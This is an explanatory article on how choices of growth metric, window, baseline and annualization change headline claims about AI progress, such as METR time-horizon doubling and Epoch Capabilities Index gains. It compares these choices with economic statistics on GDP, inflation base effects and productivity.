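# How the choice of growth metric and baseline shapes claims about AI progress

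## What choices lie behind a claim such as "AI doubles every seven months"?

Researchers, companies and governments usually describe the speed of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with growth rates. A growth rate expresses how much a quantity changed between dates, in a form such as "up 40%" or "doubling every seven months". The quantity may be a test score, or something less directly tied to the system's behavior, such as the amount of computing used to build it. Economists use the same arithmetic for prices and national output.

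The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI evaluation organization METR. METR timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 software and research tasks, and ran 13 AI models dating from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks. It calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. "AI doubles" is therefore loose shorthand for growth in one measurement on one collection of tasks.

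Turning measurements like these into a headline requires choosing a window, a baseline and a unit of change. The window is the period the measurement covers. METR (2026), which updated its estimates using a larger set of tasks, found that the time horizon doubled every 196 days if the window starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. These rates equal growth of about 3.6x, 6.9x and 17x per year.

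The baseline is the period, model or level with which a later value is compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a capability scale. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 2.65, its slightly older o3 scores 2.51, and GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60. GPT-5's gain can therefore be correctly reported as 0.14 over o3 or 1.05 over GPT-4. An unusual value in the baseline period can also distort a growth rate, which economists call a base effect.

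Analysts also choose which models to count. Most trend lines follow the frontier, the best value that any model has reached up to a given date. A burst of small releases can then make progress look faster, because each release adds a point to the chart. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, therefore prepared its data in four ways, one of which fills in a value for every day between releases. Its main conclusions held in all four.

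### The units and how to convert them

The unit of change is how the comparison is expressed. Let X₀ be the earlier value, X₁ the later one and T the number of years between them. The right-hand column gives an example in which a quantity rises from 40 to 60 in half a year. The natural logarithm, ln(X), is the power to which e (about 2.718) must be raised to give X.

| Unit | Formula | From 40 to 60 in half a year |
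|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | X₁ − X₀ | 20 |
| Percent change | 100 × (X₁ / X₀ − 1) | 50% |
| Growth factor, G | X₁ / X₀ | 1.5x |
| Log growth rate, g | ln(G) / T | 0.81 a year |
| Doubling time | ln(2) / g | 0.85 years, or 10.3 months |

These choices also arise outside AI. *What Formulas are Used to Calculate Growth Rates?*, a help page for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists eight units in which any one data series can be expressed.

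A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) a year. Doubling every seven months is therefore growth of about 3.3x a year, and doubling every four months is 8x. Conversely, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln(2) divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a tenfold yearly rise is a doubling every 3.6 months.

Comparing two growth rates gives different answers in different units. If a doubling time drops from seven months to four, the yearly growth factor rises from 3.3x to 8x, which is 2.4 times as large. Yearly percent growth rises from 228% to 700%, about three times as large. The log growth rate rises from 1.19 to 2.08, which is 1.75 times as large. Ho and colleagues use the log growth rate, so they describe this change, which the METR data hinted at for 2024, as an acceleration of 1.75x.

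A good reason to compare log growth rates is that their ratio doesn't depend on the time period. For doubling times of seven and four months, the ratio is 1.75 whether growth is measured per month, per year or per decade. The ratio of the percent growth rates is about three for yearly growth but 1.8 for monthly growth (18.9% against 10.4%).

The difference between a percent change and a change in the natural logarithm hardly matters when growth is slow, so it rarely troubles readers of economic news. Econbrowser's *Use of logarithms in economics* gives the example of a stock price whose logarithm rises by 0.04, which is a percent change of 4.08%. A doubling, however, is a percent change of 100% but raises the logarithm by only 0.69.

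### One series, four headlines

In an invented example that illustrates all three choices, a warehouse tests a sorting robot every six months and counts the parcels it handles in an hour.

| Month | Parcels an hour | Gain over six months | Percent change over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | |
| 6 | 25 | 15 | 150% |
| 12 | 55 | 30 | 120% |
| 18 | 110 | 55 | 100% |
| 24 | 120 | 10 | 9% |
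| 30 | 220 | 100 | 83% |
| 36 | 380 | 160 | 73% |
| 42 | 640 | 260 | 68% |

The claim "The robot's speed doubles every seven months" is calculated from only the first and last readings, with the whole record as the window. Speed rose from 10 to 640 in 42 months, which is a factor of 64, or six doublings. Fitting a line to the logarithms of all eight readings gives a doubling time of 7.4 months instead.

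The headline "Gains are larger than ever" is based on absolute change. The robot added 260 parcels an hour in the last six months, and its largest previous gain was 160. Any quantity that grows by a steady percentage sets such a record in every period, and so may one whose percentage growth is falling, as it is here in the last three rows.

The claim that growth is slowing uses the first year as its baseline. The robot's speed grew by a factor of 5.5 in the first twelve months and 2.9 in the last twelve, so its doubling time lengthened from 4.9 months to 7.8. This comparison measures growth as a ratio, so the large recent gains count for less because they start from a higher speed.

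The claim "yearly growth has nearly doubled" compares a 191% rise in the robot's speed over the last twelve months with a 100% rise over the twelve months before that. The earlier year, from month 18 to month 30, includes the half-year in which the robot barely improved, which makes the increase in growth look larger. Measuring growth in percent has the same effect. In log growth rates, the increase is from 0.69 to 1.07, or about one and a half times.

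The headlines "Growth is slowing" and "yearly growth has nearly doubled" describe the same final twelve months but compare them with different years. Both are arithmetically correct, and a reader who saw only one could not guess that the other was possible.

### Why steady growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart

On an ordinary chart, equal heights represent equal amounts, while on a logarithmic chart they represent equal growth factors. The step from 10 to 20 is therefore as tall on a logarithmic chart as the step from 320 to 640. MeasuringWorth, a site on historical economic data, gives the example that a 2% rise in national output is 2 when output is 100 and 20 when output is 1,000, but both rises look the same on a logarithmic chart.

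The straight line follows from a little algebra. If a quantity grows at a constant log growth rate g, its value after t years is X₀ × e^(gt). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(X) = ln(X₀) + g × t

This is the equation of a straight line that starts at ln(X₀) and has slope g. The slope is constant, and so is the yearly percentage growth, e^g − 1. If the line on such a chart bends downward, percentage growth is falling, even if the quantity itself is still climbing fast. Kwa and colleagues used the same equation for their headline figure. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against each model's release date, then calculated the doubling time as ln(2) divided by the slope.

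For the robot, a logarithmic chart would show a steep climb, an almost flat stretch from month 18 to month 24, and then a less steep climb. On an ordinary chart, the flat stretch would be a small ledge low on a curve that sweeps upward. A FRED Blog post plots real data both ways, using income per head in four American metropolitan areas. On the logarithmic chart, all four lines bend around 1980 as growth slows, but the bend is invisible on the ordinary chart.

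The opposite mistake is to read a straight line on an ordinary chart as a steady growth rate. Conversable Economist (2013), an economics blog, gives the example of an economy that starts at 100 and adds 1 every year. After two centuries it has reached 300, and its growth rate has fallen from 1% to about a third of a percent.

### Which quantities can double

A count of parcels has a true zero, so "twice as many parcels" means something, but some AI measures have no true zero. The usual vocabulary for this difference comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by which changes to the numbers leave their meaning intact.

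On a ratio scale, such as length, the only change that preserves the scale is multiplying every value by a constant, as in converting feet to inches. This leaves ratios the same, so a length that is double another is double in any unit. On an interval scale, one may also add a constant, because the zero is a convention. Temperature is Stevens's example. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a 100% increase in the Celsius number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68, or 36%, and neither percentage measures a proportional increase in heat. Ratios between differences do stay the same, so a rise of 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise of 10, and the equivalent rise of 36 degrees Fahrenheit is twice a rise of 18.

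The type of scale determines which growth claims make sense. Percent changes, growth factors and doubling times need a ratio scale because they divide one value by another. Stevens also allowed logarithms only on ratio scales. On an interval scale, it still makes sense to say that progress was twice as fast this year as last year, because that claim compares two differences.

Percentages of correct answers fit neither type, as *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) points out, because they have limits at both ends. A score of 60% cannot double, and gains must shrink near the top whatever happens to the underlying ability. The paper also rejects Stevens's idea that the type of scale should decide which calculations a researcher may perform, because "forbidden" ones have often given useful results. That objection seems right about calculations,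 but it does less to justify a phrase such as "twice as capable", where the problem is what the words could mean.

### Five measures of AI progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has a true zero, so we can say that one model took ten times the compute of another. But it is an input, so it doesn't measure how capable the resulting model is.

Algorithmic efficiency rises as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. If reaching that level took 600 units of training compute last year and takes 100 this year, efficiency has risen sixfold. The same change can also be reported as an 83% cut in compute, but because no cut can exceed 100%, ever larger efficiency gains change this figure by only a few percentage points. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so four times the compute with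 methods three times as efficient gives twelve times the effective compute.

A model's time horizon is a length of human working time, not the time the AI spends working, which is usually much less. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer, and reads off the task length at which that chance is 50%. Hours are a ratio scale, so a doubling is well defined, but the doubling applies only to the hours. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more work to fix.

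Estimates for individual models are also rough. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's 2026 task set narrowed that interval, but its running table of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

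A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a benchmark score is normally the share that a model gets right. The practical range of scores can be narrower than 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and that faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Scores rank models fairly well, but the differences between scores are much harder to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from 2026, illustrates this with a school test, where a pupil who gets six out of ten answers right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

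The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to get around the limits of single tests by combining many of them, 41 according to Epoch AI's overview. The method is that of Ho and colleagues. Each model m gets a capability C, each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores through the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

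where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Only the difference C − D enters the formula, so adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The zero is therefore arbitrary, and so is the size of the unit.

Epoch AI sets the scale of the ECI by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, a rise of 15%. The original scale of Ho and colleagues puts zero at the difficulty of one particular benchmark. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the version, and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a rise of 46% or 35%. These percentages are meaningless because they depend on where the scale puts its zero. The ECI can support comparisons of slopes, such as "the index rose twice as fast after 2024 as before", but even these depend on the choice of curve. The y-axis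 essay objects that other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently, though it grants that the chart would look broadly the same.

The same progress can look linear on the ECI and exponential when measured by time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains on the ECI correspond to exponential growth in hours. Ho and colleagues found that their frontier rose by a steady 0.55 units a year, which their formula converts to a time horizon that grows about 7.6x a year, doubling roughly every four months. Because of this difference in scale, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon, but not of the ECI, before looking for acceleration.

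## What happens when a gain over a few months is stated as a yearly rate?

Annualizing turns growth over any window into the growth that a full year would bring if the pace held throughout. If a quantity grows by a factor G in m months, its annualized growth factor is

G^(12/m)

A gain is annualized by raising its growth factor to the number of such periods in a year. A 20% gain over three months becomes 1.2 to the fourth power, or 2.07x, which is an annualized rate of 107%. Multiplying 20% by four gives only 80% because it leaves out compounding. The same 20% gain comes to 8.9x a year if it took one month and 1.1x if it took two years. Declines follow the same rule, so a price that halves in three months is falling at an annualized rate of 94%.

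### Short windows magnify errors

Every measurement contains some error, and the exponent acts on the error as well as on the growth. Suppose that the natural logarithm of each reading has a standard error of s, meaning that it typically misses the true value by about that much. With s = 0.3, a reading that is one standard error too high is 35% too high, and one that is one standard error too low is 26% too low. Growth over a window is the difference between two such logarithms. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of s × √2. Annualizing then multiplies both the log growth and its error by 12/m:

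standard error of the annualized log growth rate = (12/m) × s × √2

A quantity that grows 10x a year has a natural log growth rate of 2.30. If its logarithm is measured with an independent standard error of 0.3 at each end of a three-month window, the yearly rate has a standard error of 4 × 0.3 × 1.41, or 1.70. Estimates within one standard error of the true rate therefore range from 0.61 to 4.00 in logarithms, or from 1.8x to 55x a year. This range shrinks quickly as the window widens.

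| Window | True growth within the window | Standard error of the annualized log rate | Yearly growth, one standard error either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8x | 1.70 | 1.8x to 55x |
| 6 months | 3.2x | 0.85 | 4.3x to 23x |
| 12 months | 10x | 0.42 | 6.5x to 15x |
| 24 months | 100x | 0.21 | 8x to 12x |

If the errors follow a bell curve, about one estimate in three will fall outside these ranges.

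An error of 0.3 is not unusually large for AI measurements. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 implies a log error of about 0.6 if it is a 95% interval. Two models that METR tests on the same tasks probably share part of that error. The shared part cancels in a comparison, so the error in a growth rate may be smaller than the formula suggests.

Taking a few more readings inside a short window only slightly reduces the error in the estimated growth rate. A line fitted through five evenly spaced readings has an error about 11% smaller than a comparison of the first reading with the last. Doubling the length of the window halves the error.

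### Why statistical offices annualize anyway

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, annualizes most quarterly growth rates so that readers can compare them with yearly ones. In its example, gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total output) grows 3.0% in one year and then at an annual rate of 3.6% in the next quarter, so readers can see that growth has picked up. If the BEA reported the quarterly rate of about 0.9% instead, readers would have to compound it themselves to make the comparison.

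BEA does not annualize changes in monthly series such as personal income, because doing so would exaggerate them too much. It also leaves changes in volatile quarterly series such as corporate profits at quarterly rates.

The pandemic made even GDP figures hard to interpret. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate)* (2020) reports that real GDP, which is output adjusted for price changes, rose at an annual rate of 33.1% in the third quarter of 2020, after falling at an annual rate of 31.4% in the second. A reader comparing the two rates might wrongly conclude that the economy had recovered slightly more than it had lost.

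The fourth root of each yearly growth factor gives the change within that quarter. Output fell by 9.0% (0.686^(1/4) = 0.910) and then rose by 7.4% (1.331^(1/4) = 1.074). Multiplying 0.910 by 1.074 gives 0.978, so the economy was still 2.2% smaller than in the first quarter.

Undoing a fall takes a larger percentage rise, because the rise starts from a lower base, and annualizing widens the gap between the two percentages. A 9.0% fall over three months takes a 9.9% rise over the next three to undo. As yearly rates, these become a 31.4% fall and a 45.8% rise.

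Annualizing also enlarged the revisions. BEA first estimated the second-quarter fall in GDP at 32.9%, then revised it to 31.7% in *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Second Estimate)* (2020) and to 31.4% by October. The total revision of 1.5 points in the annual rate corresponds to half a point of quarterly growth.

BEA also annualizes dollar amounts, by multiplying a quarter's output by four. When it reported that GDP in current dollars had fallen by $2.04 trillion and then risen by $1.64 trillion, the output of a single quarter had fallen by about $0.5 trillion and then risen by about $0.4 trillion. Multiplying by four leaves the percentage error unchanged, so a quarter's output that is 2% too high gives a yearly figure that is 2% too high. Raising a growth factor to the fourth power, by contrast, roughly quadruples a small percentage error.

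Other offices have decided that annualizing distorts growth too much to justify the easier comparison. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, made this case in its *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007). Its task force rejected the idea that an annualized rate forecasts the year's growth. It accepted that users want a rate they can read like an interest rate, but considered the exaggerated volatility a worse problem and recommended year-on-year rates instead. The OECD (2024) still reports quarterly GDP growth without annualizing it, and warns that its US figure therefore differs from BEA's. European GDP releases also use plain quarterly rates, according to Econbrowser's *some economic data release conventions* (2020). A headline comparing American and European growth may therefore set an annualized rate beside a quarterly one, which is roughly a quarter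 as large for the same growth.

### Slow rates and jumpy ones

Year-on-year rates avoid the exponent, but they are slow to register change. The National Bank of Belgium (NBB) explains why in *The perils of tracking year-on-year inflation*, a post from 2023. Let P(t) be the consumer price index in month t. The NBB's mathematical notes define year-on-year inflation Y and annualized one-month inflation M as follows:

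1 + Y(t) = P(t) / P(t−12)

1 + M(t) = (P(t) / P(t−1))^12

Multiplying twelve consecutive monthly price ratios gives the yearly ratio, so

1 + Y(t) = (1 + M(t))^(1/12) × (1 + M(t−1))^(1/12) × … × (1 + M(t−11))^(1/12)

Year-on-year inflation is an average of twelve annualized monthly rates, so a price change from eleven months ago counts as much as this month's. Consecutive year-on-year figures share eleven of their twelve months, so the difference between them depends equally on the month that enters and the month that leaves, which causes base effects.

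The one-month rate, by contrast, is volatile. A monthly price rise of 0.165% corresponds to 2% a year, so a change of a tenth or two of a percentage point, which food or energy prices can easily cause, moves the annualized rate by one or two points. A three-month rate is less volatile but can still change abruptly. EconSnapshot's *On measuring trend inflation* (2024) notes that it can drop sharply just because a high reading from four months ago has fallen out of the average.

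The economist Jan Eeckhout proposed a compromise that he calls instantaneous inflation. In an abstract reprinted in Econbrowser's *Instantaneous Inflation*, he objects that the year-on-year rate reports inflation with a six-month delay. The rate is an average over the past year, so it describes conditions at the middle of that year and is out of date when inflation is moving fast. His measure keeps all twelve months but gives recent ones much more weight. The Financial Planning Association (2024) lists the weights, which add up to 12 and range from 4.10 for the newest month to 0.0002 for the oldest. They are proportional to the fourth powers of 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 1, so the newest three months account for three quarters of the total.

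The table compares the four measures. The last column assumes that random shocks hit each month's inflation independently.

| Measure | Weight on the newest month | Average age of the price changes | Noise, with the one-month rate as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month rate, annualized | 100% | 0.5 months | 1.00 |
| Three-month rate, annualized | 33% | 1.5 months | 0.58 |
| Instantaneous inflation | 34% | 2.1 months | 0.47 |
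| Year-on-year rate | 8% | 6 months | 0.29 |

Instantaneous inflation cuts the delay from six months to two, but it is about 60% noisier than the year-on-year rate, and the extra noise turned out to matter. In an early version of his paper, Eeckhout used data released in January 2023 to put US inflation back at the 2% target and eurozone inflation at 4%, and took this as a sign that high inflation had ended. The Financial Planning Association's worked example applies the same weights one month later and gets 4.0% for the United States, although revisions to the price data may explain some of the difference. That spring the NBB applied the measure to the euro area and saw no downward trend.

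The European Central Bank (ECB) deals with this problem by looking at growth over several periods together. *The influence of base effects on annual monetary growth rates* (2000) describes how the bank tracked the euro area's money supply. Its main measure was a three-month average of 12-month growth rates, but it also watched one-month changes, which it warned against overemphasizing, and annualized rates over periods shorter and longer than a year. The ECB was still comparing periods in a later speech on the euro area outlook and monetary policy. The speaker noted that domestic inflation remained high at 4.2%, but took a drop in the three-month rate for services, from 3.4% to 2.6%, as a sign that domestic inflation would ease.

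### AI capabilities arrive in steps

Unlike prices, which change a little every day, the AI frontier moves only when a company releases a better model. Growth measured over a short window therefore depends on whether a release falls within it, even if every measurement is perfect.

Suppose the frontier on some measure grows exactly 10x a year, with a release every four months that multiplies it by 2.15. A three-month window that starts just before a release contains one release, and the annualized rate is 2.15 to the fourth power, or 21.5x. A three-month window that ends just before a release contains none, and shows no growth. A six-month window contains one release or two, which gives an annualized rate of 4.6x or 21.5x. Only a window of a year, or another whole multiple of four months, always gives 10x, and real releases are too irregular for an analyst to choose such a window.

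The errors also usually overstate growth. People tend to ask whether progress has sped up just after an impressive release, so their window usually ends right after a jump. Benjamin Todd is careful about this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is a single data point.

### Todd's revenue series

Todd regards revenue as the benchmark that is hardest to game, since it records what customers will pay. Revenue also accumulates every day and doesn't wait for releases. He adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's, and gives these growth rates:

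- 2024: 3.2x
- 2025: 4.7x
- 2026: "8x annualised to date"

The figures for 2024 and 2025 cover whole years, but the 2026 figure covers only a few months. If "to date" means three months, revenue had grown by a factor of 1.68, compared with 1.47 at the 2025 pace. So the apparent jump in yearly growth from 4.7x to 8x comes from revenue being about 14% higher than it would have been at the 2025 pace.

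Todd attributes this to a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI has been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic 10x, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. This can happen even if no company accelerates. If one company starts at 10 and grows 3.5x every year, and another starts at 1 and grows 10x, their combined revenue grows 4.1x in the first year, then 4.9x, 6.4x and 8.0x.

The mix cannot account for all of the 8x, however. Anthropic did not yet have a majority of the revenue when Todd was writing. Even if the two companies had been the same size, with OpenAI growing 4x, the top of its range, and Anthropic growing 10x, the total would have grown 7x. At least part of the rest came from Anthropic growing faster than its own trend. Todd reports that its revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81x in the first three months of 2026, which means it tripled in that time. He doubted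 this could last, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve the demand.

Later figures support his point. Anthropic reports a "run rate", which converts recent sales into a yearly amount. According to Ehsan's (2026) *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees. This annualizes a level, as BEA does with dollars of output. Annualizing the growth of the run rate is a further step, and the results depend heavily on the window. The run rates in the table come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* for July 2025 and January 2026, Fortune (2026) for May, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* for July 2026, and Ehsan for the end of September and October.

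| Window | Run rate, billions of dollars | Growth factor | Annualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to January 2026 | 4 to 9 | 2.3x | 5.1x |
| January to May 2026 | 9 to 47 | 5.2x | 142x |
| May to July 2026 | 47 to 65 | 1.4x | 7.0x |
| July to September 2026 | 65 to 71 | 1.1x | 1.7x |
| September to October 2026 | 71 to 81 | 1.1x | 4.9x |
| July 2025 to October 2026 | 4 to 81 | 20x | 11x |

These rates are rough because some of the run rates are minimums and some have no exact date. If the January to May window covered five months instead of four, the annualized rate would be 53x, not 142x. Because each run rate is rounded to the nearest billion, the October rate could be anywhere from 4.1x to 5.7x. The rate for the 15-month window is much less sensitive to such details, and it agrees with the 10x a year that Todd gave as Anthropic's longer-term trend.

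### When the trend really turns

A long window, however, detects a real change late, which is a drawback for anyone watching for a sudden acceleration in AI. Suppose that growth switches from 4x a year to 10x. Three months later, a three-month window gives 10x. A 12-month window gives 5.0x, because nine of those months came before the switch, and it will take nine more months to show the full change.

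If the noise comes from measurement error, a short window is no more reliable than a long one at detecting a change in growth. Three months after growth speeds up, the quantity is 26% above its old trend. With s = 0.3, the standard error in comparing two readings is about 53%, whichever window the analyst chooses. Annualizing the three-month window multiplies both the signal and the error by four, so the change looks bigger but is no more certain. Even an analyst who knew the old growth rate exactly would have to wait about eleven months for the quantity to rise two standard errors above the old trend. Better measurements, or several independent measures that agree, would shorten that wait.

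The reply is right if the readings are accurate and the noise comes from real ups and downs in growth. In that case, the older months in a long window add their own fluctuations but no information about the new pace. If monthly shocks are again assumed to be independent, the switch shows up with half as much noise in the three-month window as in the 12-month one.

Company accounts, such as Anthropic's for the third quarter of 2026, are closer to this second case. Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third.

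| Quarter of 2026 | Growth on the same quarter of 2025 | Growth on the previous quarter, annualized |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 14.7x | 36x |
| Third | 12.3x | 4.6x |

The slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth is severe in the quarterly rate but barely visible in the year-on-year rate. Newspapers reported the same results both ways on the same day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) used the year-on-year rate, and Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) used the quarterly one.

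Todd left open whether Anthropic would keep growing 10x a year once it could no longer take market share from OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's pace. The quarterly figure, a rate of 4.6x, is much closer to OpenAI's 3–4x. It covers only one quarter, and Anthropic warned investors in its filing to expect slower growth in its run rate, possibly much slower.

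## How does the starting point change the trend?

A growth rate depends as much on the value at the start of its window as on the value at the end. For the same end value, a lower starting value gives a higher rate. The start of a window such as "the last 12 months" moves forward each day, so a yearly rate can rise or fall even when nothing new happens.

### Base effects in inflation

The ECB's *Base effects and their impact on HICP inflation in early 2005* (2005) sets out the arithmetic for the HICP, the euro area's main consumer price index. Let p(t) be the index in month t. Year-on-year inflation is approximately 100 × [ln p(t) − ln p(t−12)], and subtracting the previous month's figure gives

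change in yearly inflation = 100 × [ln p(t) − ln p(t−1)] − 100 × [ln p(t−12) − ln p(t−13)]

The first term is this month's price change, which enters the 12-month window. The second is the price change in the same month a year ago, which drops out and is, in the technical sense, the base effect.

The ECB's example is energy. The table expresses its percentages as price levels, with December 2002 as 100.

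| Month | Energy price level | Change on the previous month | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | 100.0 | | |
| January 2003 | 103.1 | +3.1% | |
| December 2003 | 101.8 | | +1.8% |
| January 2004 | 102.7 | +0.9% | −0.4% |

Energy prices rose 0.9% in January 2004, yet their yearly inflation rate fell from 1.8% to −0.4%. The 3.1% jump of January 2003 had counted toward the December rate but not the January one. The difference between the two monthly changes, 0.9 minus 3.1, accounts for the whole fall of 2.2 percentage points.

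Kunovac and Luketina (2024), in *The role of base effects in the slowdown of consumer inflation*, describe a similar month in Croatia. Prices rose 1.15% in April 2023, but yearly inflation fell from 10% to 8.5% because the 2.65% rise of April 2022 dropped out of the yearly comparison. The same effect can raise inflation. Euro area inflation rose from 2.4% to 2.9% in December 2023 because a steep fall in energy prices in December 2022 had just dropped out. Some commentators misread this as a new wave of price increases.

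The technical definition of a base effect counts the price change in every base month, even an ordinary one. Clothing prices drop every January and July because of the sales, so when one large drop leaves the twelve-month window, a similar one usually replaces it. For economic purposes, the ECB therefore offers a narrower definition, which counts only the unusual part of the change in the base month. In January 2004, German health care reform helped push euro area health prices up by 5.7%, compared with an average January rise of 0.9%, so the base effect under this definition was 4.8 points. Health made up 4.0% of the index, which means this would take about 0.2 points off overall inflation a year later. The ECB concedes that deciding what counts as unusual takes judgment.

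With the narrower definition, economists can separate the effect of new price changes from the effect of unusual price changes a year earlier. The ECB's *Accounting for recent and prospective movements in HICP inflation* (2008) does this for the year to November 2007, when inflation rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. Energy base effects contributed 0.2 percentage points of the rise, and price changes during 2007 contributed the remaining 1.0 point.

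### The same effect on the AI frontier

Epoch AI publishes the score and release date of each model that set a record on the ECI, so the same decomposition works for AI. The 12-month gain is the current record minus the record a year earlier. It rises when a new model sets a record, and it falls when an old record turns one year old and becomes the baseline.

| Date | Event | Change in the gain, in points | 12-month gain, in points |
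|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro sets a record | +2.0 | 18.4 |
| December 17, 2025 | o1 becomes the baseline | −6.0 | 12.4 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex sets a record | +1.2 | 13.6 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro sets a record | +2.3 | 15.9 |
| March 31, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro becomes the baseline | −2.0 | 13.9 |
| April 16, 2026 | o3 becomes the baseline | −2.4 | 11.5 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro sets a record | +3.2 | 14.7 |
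| June 9–10, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 sets a record and o3-pro becomes the baseline | +0.3 | 15.0 |
| August 7, 2026 | GPT-5 becomes the baseline | −2.5 | 12.5 |

On December 17, 2025, the yearly gain fell by a third, although the record score did not change. The gain fell because OpenAI's o1 had beaten the previous record by six points exactly a year earlier, and that jump no longer counted toward the yearly gain. If five points equal one doubling of the time horizon, yearly growth dropped from about 13x to less than 6x.

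Only part of that fall is a base effect in the narrower sense. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace it would have gained 3.7 points in the 96 days before o1, so about 2.3 of o1's six points were unusual. The rest of the fall is normal for a frontier that moves in steps. Each step eventually leaves the window, and new records normally make up for it.

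Base effects are also predictable, because the old values are already known. In early 2008 the ECB calculated that they would take about a percentage point off inflation by November if no new shocks occurred. By the same method, an analyst with Epoch AI's data in August 2026 could work out that the 12-month gain would lose another 5.1 points by December 11, as three more records became the baseline. New models would have to add 5.1 points in those four months to keep the gain at 12.5.

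### Measuring from one peak to the next

Productivity trends also depend on the starting point. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, and in a recession companies rarely cut output and hours at the same rate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore compares whole business cycles, from one economic peak to the next, so that each period contains one recession and one expansion.

In the recession that began in 2007, output fell by 6.7% but hours worked fell by 9.9%, and productivity jumped by 5.4% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2009. Productivity growth measured up to the third quarter of 2016 therefore depends heavily on whether the measurement starts before or after that year.

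| Start of the window | Yearly productivity growth to the third quarter of 2016 |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2007 (the peak) | 1.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2008 | 1.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2009 | 0.7% |

Even when growth is measured from a peak, how fast it looks depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the last peak, at the end of 2019. That is nearly 50% faster than the 1.5% of the previous cycle, but the same as the average since 1947. The current cycle is also unfinished, so its rate could still change a lot. The rate for the previous cycle, which began in 2007, was 1.1% in 2016 and 1.5% once the cycle was complete, though data revisions may explain some of the difference.

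AI has no recessions, but an analyst can apply the same principle by starting and ending at the same point in the release cycle. A window that opens just before one jump and closes just after another contains one jump too many for its length. The 18.4-point gain of December 2025 has this flaw, because its baseline was the record just before o1's release. If both ends fall on days when a record was set, the window includes the wait before each jump in it.

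Measured this way, ECI growth is much steadier. Five models set records between September 2024 and June 10, 2025, roughly a year or more before Claude Fable 5. ECI grew by 13.4 to 15.0 points a year from each of them to Fable 5, while the rolling 12-month gain in the table ranged from 11.5 to 18.4. But the method needs a long window. A US business cycle in the early 1980s lasted only six quarters, and its productivity growth of 1.1% is a poor guide to the longer trend even though it is measured from peak to peak.

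### Showing the level beside the rate

The bureau also plots the level of productivity beside the path it would have followed at its earlier growth rates. The chart shows that productivity had only just returned to its 1947–2007 trend line in 2009, though that year's 5.4% growth might have looked like a boom on its own. By the third quarter of 2016, productivity was 10% below the trend line.

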